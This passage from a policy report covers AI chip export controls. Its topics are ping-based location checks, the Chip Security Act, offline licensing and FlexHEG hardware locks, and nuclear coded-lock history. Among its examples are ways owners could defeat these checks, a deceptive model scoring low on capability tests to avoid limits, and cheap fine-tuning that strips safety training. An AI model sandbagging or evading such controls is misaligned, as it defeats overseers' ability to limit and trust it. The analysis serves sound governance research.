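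Ruling out a country is harder when the chip is near its border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark server in the city would need to receive the chip's reply within about a millisecond to rule China out. That includes the time the chip spends preparing its signature, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the possible distance. Supporters often say the method is precise to about 50 miles (80 km). Guaranteeing that would require a round trip of roughly half a millisecond, which is possible only if a landmark server is very close to the chip.

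### What the timing depends on

The speed of light is about as dependable as an assumption can be, but a reply shows only that something with the chip's private key answered. If smugglers could extract the key, they could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore and run the chip in Shenzhen, and every reply would still appear valid.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel regard this as a real danger when the attacker has the chip. Unlike Google's employees, who have no reason to attack their own security keys, a smuggler has a strong motive to attack a chip and can spend months doing so. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

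The trusted computing base therefore includes the key's storage, the program that signs, the landmark servers, and the list of which chip belongs where. Where the signing happens matters too. Many recent AI chips have a *trusted execution environment*, an area that stays isolated from the rest of the machine's software and can prove the chip's identity. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical analysis, summarises three options that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered:

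| Where the signing happens | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Cheapest | Least secure |
| Firmware, the low-level software built into a device | A compromise between the other two | Less secure than hardware |
| Hardware | Most secure | Can't cover chips already sold |

CSET preferred firmware. R Street Institute objects that a network path into the isolated area would endanger the secrets stored there. The bill's supporters reply that chips already use such channels to prove their identity remotely, so a location check would only extend them. Both sides have a point. The extra code could be very short, but every customer, including those who have never smuggled chips, has to trust any code that can run inside the isolated area.

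An attacker could also change a chip's apparent position by delaying its replies to some landmark servers more than others. This can mislead a system that estimates location from average network speeds. A system that uses only the upper limit on network speed is safe from this attack, but it leaves a much larger area where the chip might be.

### What CSET recommended

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most detailed assessment of these methods. It evaluates whether each one is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

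| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in chips for checking | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a list of the owner's chips | No |
| GPS | The chip's position comes from satellite signals | No |
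| Network topology | The networks a chip connects to suggest where it is | No |
| Ping-based verification | A server times the chip's replies | Yes |

All five rejected methods failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

To compare the remaining two methods, inspections and pings, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections didn't find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. But all the scenarios came from one model, so running so many does little to test that model's assumptions. CSET still wants inspections, mainly to investigate the leads that pings produce.

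It called the overall cost feasible but "non-trivial". IAPS had put the cost of its scheme at under $1 million in 2024. CSET considered networks of anywhere from 39 to 500 landmark servers.

CSET concluded that location checks would improve enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also warned of significant shortcomings that it thought had received too little attention in the debate. For instance, some export-controlled chips have no trusted execution environment, and a chip that hasn't been smuggled can still lose its connection.

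Location checks also have a gap while chips are being shipped. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, leaving the port, and moving the goods through other countries. A chip in a crate has no power, so it can be unable to respond to pings for nearly all of this process. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* likewise notes that the method shows little about chips in transit or storage.

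The researchers' advice to the government was:

- Let companies choose their own method at first, then require whichever works best after a trial period.
- Make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if it changes hands several times.
- Have an independent organisation, certified by BIS, run the servers.

The last recommendation deals with a conflict of interest. A chipmaker earns the same from a chip no matter who ends up with it, so it has little reason to look hard for chips that go missing.

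### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Senate on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group of four representatives introduced a House version six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* record at wtfvote.us.

Under that text, an exported chip must have a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to check whether somebody has diverted it. A July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives lists several that would count:

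- periodic audits or stocktaking at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic certificates from a US-headquartered company that it still has secure control of the chips
- ping-based location verification

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes long passages from the March text, which also begins its list of mechanisms with periodic audits. Rehman reads the text as requiring only one mechanism, chosen by the Commerce Department, so the Act could take effect without any chip answering a ping. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", since an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive. Nuclear inspectors make some of their visits at random for this reason.

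The deadlines became longer between the two versions that Rehman compares.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| A security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| A rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| An assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
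| Use of the stronger mechanisms | The government must require them if suitable | The government may require them, up to two years after the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as the end of 2030, though the department could move faster. The Act also requires reliable checks only "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves much open to dispute.

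The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause from an earlier version of the bill about mechanisms that could hinder a chip's work, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch turns a chip off remotely, and geofencing stops it from working outside a permitted area. The Action Fund describes both as forbidden, but the clause only prevents anyone from reading the bill as *requiring* them.

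In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates a small public cost: BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate excludes most of what chipmakers would spend on the mechanisms, because the law on such estimates doesn't treat new conditions for an export licence as a mandate on business.

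### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they "never put anything in writing". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays the interview.

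Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, so the only account of the conversation comes from a politician who wants the bill to pass. But other evidence is consistent with that account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund mentions working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips and quotes Nvidia calling software-based checks "technically feasible to develop". A prototype doesn't show whether the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it. The industry can therefore fairly call the method "untested", but its claim that the method is "infeasible" looks increasingly hard to defend.

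Nvidia already has software that could do some of the location checking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to adopt it.

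By then the bill had a faster route through Congress. In July, Senator Jim Banks's office reposted in *Tech* (2026) a report that the bill would go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted the support of Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). At a hearing the same day, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final defence bill, and neither chamber had voted on it.

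### After a chip goes missing

A chip that fails its location check keeps working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents this as an advantage, and it is one for honest customers, because a network fault can't shut down a hospital's computers. But it also means the safeguard can only detect misplaced chips, not disable them. A chip in Shenzhen can't reply fast enough to pass for one in Singapore, because its signal can't travel faster than light, but it can still be used to train a model.

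The March text would at least require a company to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it is allowed to be, after a reasonable time for repairs. This resembles refusal by default, because the owner needs positive proof of the chip's location and a lack of evidence of smuggling isn't enough. However, missing proof leads to a report rather than a refusal.

Someone then has to interpret the report. A chip that misses a check may be in a warehouse, in a repair shop, behind a broken connection or in China. If the system covers two million chips and 0.1% of them miss a monthly check for innocent reasons, there would be 2,000 false alarms a month, or 200 for each of the ten extra employees in the budget estimate, even if they did nothing else. An attack that knocked out some landmark servers could add thousands more in an afternoon.

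Data centres with no outside connection, like those in the SL5 draft for protecting model weights, could not answer pings. The bill allows audits and company certificates instead, so location checks at the best-defended sites would still depend on people.

Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would return the same result in either case. A separate bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres.

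When an alarm is real, BIS will rarely get the chips back from China. But it can stop sales to the reseller who lost them, prosecute people within reach of US law, and inspect the reseller's other customers. Feldgoise says enforcement aims to break up large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible. A late alarm still helps with that, because a ring that loses its supplier can't send the next 8,000 chips.

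Congressman Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in the new year, which would require advanced chips to have a valid licence before they could connect.

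## Chips that run only with a valid licence

Congressman Foster's planned bill points beyond location checks to a stronger safeguard, a chip that stops working unless somebody keeps authorising it. Researchers call this *offline licensing*. A regulator signs a small file, the licence, which lets one particular chip do a set amount of computing before it halts. This licence is separate from the export licence that a seller gets from BIS.

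Chipmakers already sell processors with some functions that customers must buy a licence to unlock. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives the example of Intel On Demand.

### From issue to renewal

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a minimal version that a chipmaker could send to existing chips as a firmware update:

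1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number. If the regulator approves, it signs a file containing that number, a serial number for the licence, and a budget of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work.
2. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks that the regulator signed it, that the identity number matches, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. If no licence passes, the chip does no computing.
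3. If one passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the budget to a meter, and runs normally while the meter counts down.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The time a licence lasts is simple to work out:

running time = budget ÷ clock speed

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second, it would last just under eight days.

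The chip needs regular permission to stay on, like a train that brakes when the driver lets go of a pedal. The system fails closed, so the chip stops if a smuggler never applies for a licence, if the regulator refuses one, or if the connection between them breaks. Nobody has to know where the chip is or suspect its owner. By contrast, a regulator can't reliably send an "off" command to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place, as Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*.

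Offline licensing also suits data centres with no outside connection, which can't respond to location checks. Their owners can email the chips' identity numbers from another computer and carry the licences in on a disk.

Some versions of the licence also have an expiry date, as Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) note in *Resourced Authority*. Petrie's 2024 version has only the budget, so an owner could save up licences and keep running chips long after the regulator stopped issuing licences. The regulator could respond by demanding signed proof that each chip has used its earlier licences. An expiry date solves the problem more directly, but only if the chip has a clock that its owner can't set back.

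Regulators would also have to choose how long each licence lasts. If they discover a dangerous training run and stop signing licences, chips with eight days left on their licences can keep running until those days are up. Hourly licences would stop them much sooner, but an hour-long network fault would also shut down data centres that follow the rules. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which gives owners time to repair a connection or get their licences another way.

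### Three designs for the meter

The firmware version relies on security features that chips already have. Petrie concluded from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 has the most important ones, and estimated that a fairly robust version would take about six months to develop. But its defences against physical attacks on the chip would be limited. Designers have proposed two kinds of dedicated hardware that would be harder to defeat, and a third option that reuses counters already on the chip.

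Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small *security blocks* across the chip. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The block has its own meter and performs a small but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data. When the meter reaches zero, the block stops doing that work, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

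Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so even 10,000 blocks would take up only a small share of them:

(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The main strength of this design is its use of many blocks. An attacker usually has to find only one weak point, but here would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The blocks also contain no secret key to steal, because they need only the regulator's public key to check a signature.

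Repeating the block doesn't help if its design has a flaw, since every copy would share that flaw. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different designs on each chip, including some that use no cryptography. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for each block's defences against physical attack. The blocks are also spread across the chip's surface, with no single barrier around them.

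*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, which concentrates the protection in one sealed enclosure. The enclosure holds the AI chip and a *guarantee processor*, which sits between the chip and everything outside. This processor can count operations, check licences and enforce other rules, which authorised parties can update. It can also block the chip if a required update, due for example every three months, does not arrive.

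A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows traces if somebody opens it. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), this is enough for checking claims about what a chip has already done. It is a detective safeguard, because an inspector has to look for the traces. Guarantees about what a chip will do in future need a *tamper-responsive* enclosure, which permanently disables the chip before an intruder can get around the rules, for example by blowing tiny fuses inside it. This enclosure needs sensors to detect the intrusion, but no inspector.

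One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, and a full processor can enforce much more complicated rules. However, an attacker who defeats that processor defeats the whole system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow the chip by handling all its traffic. A false alarm could also destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

Reusing the chip's existing performance counters would be the cheapest option. The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and data traffic, and extra logic could stop it when a count reaches the licence's limit. But engineers built these counters for debugging, and Monfared, Ganji and colleagues warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them. Ansari considers this the weakest of the three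 designs against a hostile owner, but suitable for domestic rules that cloud companies are willing to follow.

Monfared and colleagues tested a way to detect hidden work without trusting the counters. An outside computer sends the chip a calculation and times the answer. If a supposedly idle chip takes twice as long as it should, it is probably busy with something else. The timings are only statistical evidence and can't stop the chip.

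### What the chip can and can't check

A chip can enforce a rule only if it can measure whether somebody has broken it.

| Rule | What the chip can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on operations | How many operations it has performed | Whether they served a medical project or a weapons project |
| A limit on links between chips | Which chips it exchanges data with, and how fast | Whether several separate clusters are training the same model |
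| A requirement for signed code | Whether an approved party signed the program | Whether the program is harmless |
| A limit on a test score | How the model scored | Whether the model deliberately did badly |

The rule about test scores is the most ambitious. Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG chips could test a model regularly during training and stop the training if its abilities exceeded a set level. They acknowledge that such tests are very hard to make reliable when somebody has trained the model to underperform. A deceptive model could score below the limit and comply with every other rule in the table.

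Some harmful jobs are also too small for a computing budget to prevent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A budget low enough to prevent that would make the chip useless.

### The people who sign the licences

Chips can't judge whether a use is harmful, so that judgment moves to whoever signs the licences. Chandra and colleagues similarly use hardware to supply evidence of which model ran and how much computing it used, and leave a separate process to decide whether the model caused harm. People can challenge that decision.

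Regulators could not examine every renewal individually. If a million chips each needed a licence every week, 1,000 staff working 40 hours a week would have 2.4 minutes for each renewal. Reviewers would quickly develop approval fatigue. Petrie expects owners and regulators to automate most of the process, with immediate signatures for chips that already have approval.

Automatic renewal makes the safeguard much less useful against misuse by approved owners. If an approved company begins a dangerous project, its renewals continue until somebody notices and intervenes, so the safeguard depends on detection. The licence is still a structural guarantee against unlicensed use, because a stolen chip stops once its thief can't obtain licences. Regulators could examine applications properly if they reserved human approval for a few large decisions, such as opening a data centre or starting a very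 large training run.

Chandra and colleagues would give the people affected by an AI agent a say in whether it gets its computing budget. Each person can spend from an allowance of voting currency to support the agent or oppose it. If the supporters' contributions are c₁, c₂ and so on, their total support is:

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

The same formula gives the total opposition. Five supporters who spend 4 units each have a total of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who spends 36 units has a total of 36. The supporters win despite spending only 20 units between them, because the formula favours broad support over wealth. Separate safety limits apply however popular the agent is.

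The scheme covers only agents whose harm people could reverse. Chandra and colleagues also leave open how to stop an agent from manipulating the people who vote on it.

### How far the hardware has got

Ansari's April 2026 survey covers 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates each one as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. A mechanism can have two ratings if some versions of it are more advanced than others.

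Its main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for international treaties are the least mature. Inspectors can already visit data centres, and cloud companies can supply billing records. On-chip metering, hardware off-switches and FlexHEG still need research and development. Using cryptography to give several countries joint control of training runs is speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so confidential projects at chipmakers may be further ahead.

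Treaty proposals already rely on some of this hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four included kill switches, and three included offline licensing through firmware.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work had begun in April 2026, they would by that estimate become widespread between October 2031 and April 2034. Ansari expects the few companies that dominate advanced chipmaking to lose that position between about 2032 and 2036, after which governments would find it much harder to require the mechanisms in every new chip.

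The development estimate dates from 2024. AI agents have since helped two researchers verify an operating system in 102 days, so the design work may now go faster. Replacing old chips would still take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add FlexHEG to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier development.

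The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. But in April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had manufactured FlexHEG or Petrie's embedded blocks, or tested either against physical attacks.

Some funding is available. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the three main FlexHEG reports. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* invites designs and prototypes that companies could deploy within one to five years. It favours firmware updates and additions to existing chips, which avoid the wait for a new generation of hardware.

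Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested ways to slow a chip instead of stopping it, using a simulated Nvidia A100. Reducing the capacity of one of the chip's shared memories to an eighth cut its prompt-processing speed by 80%. Making that memory respond eight times more slowly cut the speed at which the chip generated replies by 80%. At a fifth of the normal speed, a ten-day job would take 50 days.

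Software can't reach these controls, so a model running on the chip couldn't switch them off. But Ma and colleagues rely on a separate detection system to decide when to use them. An expired licence could trigger the slowdown without such a system. Ansari describes a version from RAND in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

A bipartisan US bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to throttle or shut down AI models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). The bill covers models rather than chips, and it would rely on an official to recognise the danger and on the company to obey.

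### Whether somebody could steal or abuse the switch

Nvidia opposes kill switches. Its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them a gift to hackers and a permanent flaw that users can't control. Nvidia's chips also run medical scanners and air-traffic systems, so a hijacked switch could endanger lives. The company compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the statement followed a summons from Chinese regulators, who suspected that Nvidia's H20 chips could track their users.

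The company also cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it undermined trust in the technology.

Offline licensing partly answers this objection because the chip has no "off" command for a hacker to send. Someone who stole the signing key could issue licences and run smuggled chips, but could not use it to cancel a hospital's existing licence. To shut chips down, an attacker would have to block new licences until the old ones ran out, or destroy every copy of the signing key. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft does not unlock them all. FlexHEG's designers also want its hardware and software to be open to public inspection,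 unlike a secret backdoor.

Nvidia's parking-brake comparison still applies, because the regulator could stop an owner's chips by refusing to renew their licences. Public inspection can show that the mechanism works as described, but not that the people who control it will use it fairly.

In September 2026 Nvidia introduced Sentry, which can quarantine AI agents within milliseconds, according to Lacsina in *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*. Nvidia says the platform that includes Sentry also denies agents access by default and enforces its policies outside the agent's own process. Sentry is compatible with the company's earlier position if the chip's owner controls the quarantine. Nvidia also now requires overseas cloud companies to use its location-checking software, which is harder to reconcile with its stated preference for optional tools.

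### Sharing the signing key

Splitting the signing power among several parties reduces the danger from one stolen key or one corrupt official. But because the chips fail closed, it also affects who can shut them down. If there are n key holders and a licence needs m signatures, then:

keys needed to issue a licence = m

refusals needed to stop the chips = n − m + 1

Petrie suggests requiring signatures from two thirds of approved regulators. With nine regulators, a thief would need six keys to forge a licence, but any four regulators could stop the chips by refusing to sign. Requiring all nine signatures would make a licence hardest to forge, but any one regulator could shut down everyone's chips. With a simple majority, it would take five keys to issue a licence and five refusals to stop the chips.

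Petrie and colleagues propose giving this power to a group of states. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think FlexHEG's most distinctive advantages are in international agreements. Ansari compares joint approval to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, but notes that nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when one party fails to respond. Countries that import chips may also distrust any system that chip-producing countries designed and built.

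### Attacks on the hardware

A licensed chip, like one that signs location checks, has to withstand attacks by its own owner. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of current AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to protect against. Monfared and colleagues add that researchers have repeatedly broken the trusted execution environments in widely used processors.

Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect, and sets a different standard for each type of attacker. For companies and criminal groups, breaking the lock should cost more than complying. Governments with specialist laboratories can probably break individual chips, so tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

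An attack that takes separate work on each chip becomes much harder as the number of chips grows. If a specialist needed a full day to unlock one chip, unlocking 10,000 would take 100 specialists 100 days, which a government could manage but most smugglers could not. A method that worked through software alone would let attackers unlock all 10,000 almost as easily as one. A government could also try to plant a flaw in the chip's design before manufacture, which would affect every copy. Petrie recommends taking apart a random sample of finished chips to look for such changes.

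### Older chips and better algorithms

A licensing feature built into new chips would not restrict existing ones. A firmware update could add a basic version to some existing chips, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips. This would give honest companies a good reason to install it, but would have little effect on a smuggler who has neither benefit.

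Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Many of the rest belong to Chinese or smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

Better algorithms make hidden chips more dangerous because a project needs fewer of them. They also make limits on links between chips less effective. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, although it isn't clear that such methods can keep up with the frontier.

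A regulator can still withhold a licence from a single chip, however little computing a dangerous project requires. Finding the unlicensed chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. If the computing needed for a project halved every year, a project that requires 10,000 of these chips today would require 1,250 after three years. Those chips would use about 1.25 megawatts, well below that threshold.

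## Nuclear weapons: coded locks and human judgment of alarms

An AI chip that halts without a signed licence would apply an idea that US weapons designers began using in the 1960s. A *permissive action link*, or PAL, is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code, whether or not anyone has noticed an intruder. But nuclear forces have also relied on officers to judge whether a warning of attack is real, so their history offers evidence both for and against taking decisions away from people.

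### Why the United States locked its own weapons

In late 1960, inspectors from Congress toured bases in Europe where the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. By one account, they found an armed aircraft on a German runway with a German pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry on guard. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the plane started to leave without permission.

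The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had sent the inspectors, recommended electronic devices to improve control. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy halted further shipments of weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. In June 1962 he ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those that American troops held. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records the order, along with a memo in which his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, from easiest to hardest:

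1. Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for US control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seizes it.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already achieved part of the first aim. The fourth aim would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

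The basic lock kept each weapon from working until troops entered a preset number. A higher headquarters could hold this number and send it to the troops to authorise use.

Later locks also limited the number of attempts. If a lock has a six-digit code and disables the weapon after five wrong guesses, a thief has a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing correctly. A faster computer would help someone guess Saltzer and Schroeder's four-letter password, but it doesn't help here because the lock stops accepting guesses.

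### Always and never

Under officials' basic requirement, which they call the "always/never rule", a nuclear weapon must always work when the president authorises its use and never detonate otherwise. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its official handbook, sets numerical limits for "never". Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must be at most one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and at most one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash.

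Weapons meet these limits without anyone having to react. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that cause a detonation. Two switches called *stronglinks* control the path through it, and each lets current pass only after receiving its own complex signal. Another component, the *weaklink*, breaks in a fire or crash before the stronglinks do, which leaves the weapon unable to detonate.

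Extra locks make it easier to ensure that a nuclear weapon never detonates without a valid order, but harder to ensure that it always works when given one. Suppose a weapon can detonate only if two independent switches open, and each switch wrongly opens in one accident out of 1,000 and wrongly stays shut for one valid order out of 1,000. Together, the switches would wrongly allow detonation in one accident out of a million, but they would block about two valid orders out of 1,000.

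A coded lock also makes the weapon depend on communications, since troops cut off from headquarters can't obtain the code. Wiesner reassured Kennedy that headquarters could give the code to the American custodian in the field if necessary. Doing so would make the weapon as ready to use as it was before the lock was added, but would also remove the lock's protection.

### The dispute over eight zeros

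Bruce Blair, a nuclear security researcher, alleged that the US Air Force had used eight zeros as the code for its Minuteman missiles because it worried more about delayed launches than unauthorised ones, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The National Park Service says Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, including time as a Minuteman launch officer. The missiles stood in silos in the United States, so Kennedy's order for NATO weapons did not cover them directly, but Blair alleged that the Air Force had violated the spirit of the order. The military told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman missile.

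Blair (2015) replied with evidence from the Air Force's manuals. According to the 1973 edition, a panel in the launch centre should normally show 00000000, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The 1978 edition added that step. A declassified history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, described a 1977 project to remove the enabling code from the launch centre and end its "independent launch capability".

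The denial could still be narrowly true if the zeros were only a switch setting and the panel contained a different secret code. But the crew could release that code by turning a switch, so the code would not have stopped them. The history therefore supports Blair's main point that before 1977 the crews had everything they needed to unlock the missiles.

Strategic Air Command made the change to save money by employing fewer launch officers. Each officer would then be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one of the two on each shift sleep. Until then, each officer was supposed to watch the other, a detective safeguard that fails when one is asleep. Blair wrote that crews had been napping against the rules all along. Under the new system, the code was kept outside the launch room and the crew could not launch until they received it, so the lock became a structural guarantee against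 a rogue crew for the first time.

### The alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' command centre, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled sitting frozen in front of a red screen with the word "launch" on it.

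Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and had problems. Radar operators had seen nothing. He waited 23 minutes before he could be sure that no missiles were coming, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

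The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is exaggerated, according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The computer had apparently already sent the alarm up the chain of command, where other officers would probably have recognised it as false. In peacetime, Soviet forces were also physically unable to carry out a launch order until the country's leaders issued a preliminary command to open the communication channels. After that, the leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch.

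Petrov's judgment was therefore one of several layers, and the disabled channels were a structural safeguard against a hasty mistake by his superiors. They could wait because they expected enough missiles to survive an attack. One Soviet document estimated that only 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets. By contrast, the United States kept missiles ready to launch on a warning alone. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush criticised this high alert, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Russia's published doctrine has also mentioned launching on warning since 2020.

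In other incidents, people have been both good and bad checks on machines. In the mid-1970s, about thirty Soviet command centres received an order to go on combat alert because of a fault, and only one obeyed. But on 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces mistook a Korean airliner for an American spy plane and shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. The think tank Chatham House notes that the fighter pilot had reported the plane's flashing lights, but nobody on the ground took them as a reason to stop.

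The outcomes of past nuclear alarms are also weak evidence that the people who dismissed them had good judgment. No nuclear attack has ever followed an alarm, so an officer who ignored every alarm without checking it would have been right each time. Petrov's reasons for dismissing his alarm are better evidence of good judgment than the fact that he was right.

### Rules that refuse and rules that act

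A coded lock follows a fixed rule that keeps a weapon from arming without the code. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a fixed rule for ordering retaliation, often called the Dead Hand. A reserve command post would have given the order automatically if it detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the leadership. According to Podvig, the idea lacked support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way.

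Both rules remove human judgment, but launching missiles at every alarm would be wrong far more often than refusing to arm a weapon without a code. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm every ten years, and a real attack happens once in 1,000 years. There would be 100 false alarms for each real one, so launching at every alarm would be wrong about 99% of the time. Refusing to arm a weapon without a code is usually right, because the government wants to stop nearly every unauthorized attempt to arm one.

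The difference between refusing and acting is a good first guide, but it doesn't settle every case.

| Fixed rule | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|
| A weapon won't arm without a code | A valid order fails or arrives late |
| A command post retaliates automatically | A nuclear war may start |
| A weapon damages its own parts when it senses tampering | The military has to repair or replace a weapon |
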